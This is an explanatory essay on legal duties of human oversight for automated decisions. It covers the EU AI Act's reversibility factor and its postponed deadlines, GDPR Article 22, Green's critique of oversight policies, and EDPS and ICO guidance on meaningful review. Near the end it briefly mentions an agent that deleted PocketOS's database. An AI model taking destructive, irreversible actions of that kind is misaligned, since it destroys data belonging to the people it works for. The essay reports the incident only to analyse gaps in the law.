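The AI Act mentions reversibility in its rules for expanding the list of high-risk uses. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* page, the European Commission can add a use if it falls within an area already on the list and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the factors for judging that risk include how far an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means available.

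The same sentence adds that outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered" easy to correct or reverse. Australia could cancel a Robodebt demand with a few keystrokes, but under this rule, if a similar system's false debts had damaged people's fundamental rights, a government could not use that to argue that the harm was easily reversible.

However, the exclusion means that reversibility does little to distinguish one candidate use from another. The Commission can add a use only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, and any harm of that kind counts as hard to reverse. In effect, the drafters decided that severe harm is never easily reversible, although the Christmas closure shows that severity and irreversibility can occur separately.

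Another factor is whether existing law already offers effective redress, but the Commission must not count claims for damages in a system's favour. This exclusion fits the distinction between reversing an action and compensating for it, although it governs how officials classify uses and doesn't set the point at which software must stop.

### What applies in December 2026

The AI Act's oversight duties don't yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026), which took effect six days earlier, postponed them. The EU said it did this because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. The regulation didn't change the wording of Articles 7 and 14.

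| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Applies |
| UK replacement for Article 22 | Applies, fully in force since 5 February 2026 |
| AI Act Article 4, on staff knowledge of AI | Applies, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| AI Act Articles 7 and 14, for listed uses such as hiring and credit | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act Article 14, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

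Article 4 is the nearest thing in the AI Act to a current duty on automation bias. It requires organisations to support their staff's understanding of AI, which could include training on over-reliance. But the July changes clarify that organisations don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

Some systems may be exempt from Article 14 for much longer. If a company puts a hiring system on the market before December 2027, the new duties apply only once someone significantly changes its design. According to EUR-Lex, this exemption also covers copies of the same model sold after the deadline. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Many private systems will probably lose the exemption fairly soon because developers update AI products often, but companies have a reason to describe each update as minor.

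### Green's case against oversight duties

These laws depend on reviewers being able to do the job assigned to them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies from around the world, 23 of them passed or proposed laws, and argues that the great majority of research suggests people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies require.

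Green's more damaging claim is that requiring human review makes things worse by creating a false sense of security about faulty algorithms. Agencies then adopt systems they would otherwise have had to fix or reject. When a system goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the junior employee who approved the result, even though that employee had the least influence over the system.

In the UK, adding a conscientious but ineffective reviewer could leave the seller with less legal protection than having no reviewer. If a clerk's involvement is meaningful, the decision is no longer solely automated, so the seller loses the specific rights to human intervention and to challenge the decision. Under the ICO's criteria, a trained clerk with time and authority counts as meaningfully involved whether they catch 90% of wrongful closures or 10%.

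Green would require agencies to explain in writing why an algorithm suits a decision, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. An agency would have to publish this justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Green thinks human review should never make an algorithm permissible if it is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights.

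Robodebt would have struggled to pass this test. But its officials gave the Cabinet a misleading proposal, and an agency under pressure to save money could also mislead the public. Green's remedy works only if someone outside the agency can see the data and test the agency's claims. It is also designed for governments. A private marketplace has no obvious equivalent of democratic approval, and its software may gain new tools every month.

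### Why keep a human with authority

Even a reviewer who catches few mistakes can be worth having when a mistake would do serious harm. This is a reason to have a person review irreversible actions before they are taken, even if Green is right that the person will miss many mistakes. But it does not justify approving a system that would be unacceptable without that person.

People can also respond to facts that nobody anticipated. A seller may have missed an identity check because she was in hospital, and a fixed rule makes no allowance for that. Green accepts that justice in individual cases needs human judgment where a decision involves ethics or context, and he rejects both abandoning human oversight and banning government algorithms outright.

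Human review can't correct errors unless the reviewer has the authority to act on them. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS, the EU institutions' privacy regulator, points out that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used.

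The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Green objects to treating a reviewer's presence as proof of safety, and the best argument for having a reviewer is that they serve as one safeguard on a system that is already sound. The evidence on catch rates supports both positions.

### What regulators count as real intervention

In its 2025 analysis, the EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the decision, the freedom to overrule it, and "fitting intentions", meaning they want to prevent harm to the people affected.

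That last condition is easy to overlook. The analysis describes research by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to be fair, and others from one that wasn't. Participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. If a marketplace rewards clerks for closing cases quickly, they could review cases poorly even with every formal power.

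The EDPS turned its analysis into practical questions in its 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. The checklist asks whether the job description explicitly allows reviewers to override the system, and whether they can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. It also asks whether reviewers have a maximum workload per shift, whether they are free from other tasks during review, and whether more than one person independently checks high-impact decisions.

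Several questions are about measurement. Organisations should log and analyse every override, track how many errors reviewers detect, test how reviewers decide without the software, and regularly insert artificial errors. The ICO's audit guidance, *Human review*, similarly suggests giving reviewers misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. Planted errors would produce the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to publish.

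The checklist's advice to provide plain-language summaries of the system's reasoning is less well supported. The EDPS's own 2025 analysis describes a study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, in which easily understood but limited explanations made the clinicians' choices less accurate when the software's recommendation was incorrect.

The EDPS also advises that a system that often needs human correction to avoid harm should not be used until it is fixed. Green's position is similar, but he also calls for outside approval. The checklist is a self-assessment for EU institutions, and the EDPS warns that it isn't a formal test of compliance, so an organisation could fail many of its questions without breaking the law.

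### Significance instead of irreversibility

None of these laws contains an irreversibility threshold. Article 22 and its UK replacement depend on how much a decision affects a person, and Article 14 depends on the system's purpose. Under Article 7, officials consider reversibility only as one factor when classifying uses. Even the EDPS checklist has no question about whether anyone can undo the decision. Singapore's framework for AI agents does list irreversible actions as a point for human approval, but it is only advisory.

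For the marketplace, the two approaches give quite different results:

| Automated action | Under a pure irreversibility threshold | Under GDPR Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a self-employed seller's shop before Christmas | Software acts alone | Very probably restricted |
| Permanently deleting an abandoned shopping basket | Software must ask | Not restricted |
| Permanently deleting a seller's records after judging the seller a fraud risk | Software must ask | Probably restricted |
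| Permanently deleting all accounts unused for two years | Software must ask | Probably not restricted |

Significance gives the better answer in the first two cases. It covers a closure that a clerk can reverse, but too late to prevent harm, and it doesn't waste anyone's time on the basket. The ICO likewise says that freezing a bank account over suspected fraud can be a significant decision, even though the bank can lift the freeze.

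The significance test fails in the last case. In the ICO's view, software that merely applies a rule set by a person isn't making a decision, so a mistaken purge could destroy a member's last messages from a dead friend without triggering any duty of review. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database wasn't making a decision about a person either, and a coding agent like it would probably not count as high-risk under the AI Act. The GDPR separately requires organisations to protect personal data against accidental loss, but that duty doesn't require a person to approve each deletion.

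Another weakness is that the law's main protection against a permitted automated decision is the right to challenge it afterward. That right helps only if the result can still be changed. Of the rules discussed here, only the AI Act's two-person rule expressly blocks an action until people have confirmed the software's output, and it applies to biometric matches. A marketplace that wants a clerk to check every permanent deletion beforehand will usually have to set that requirement itself.
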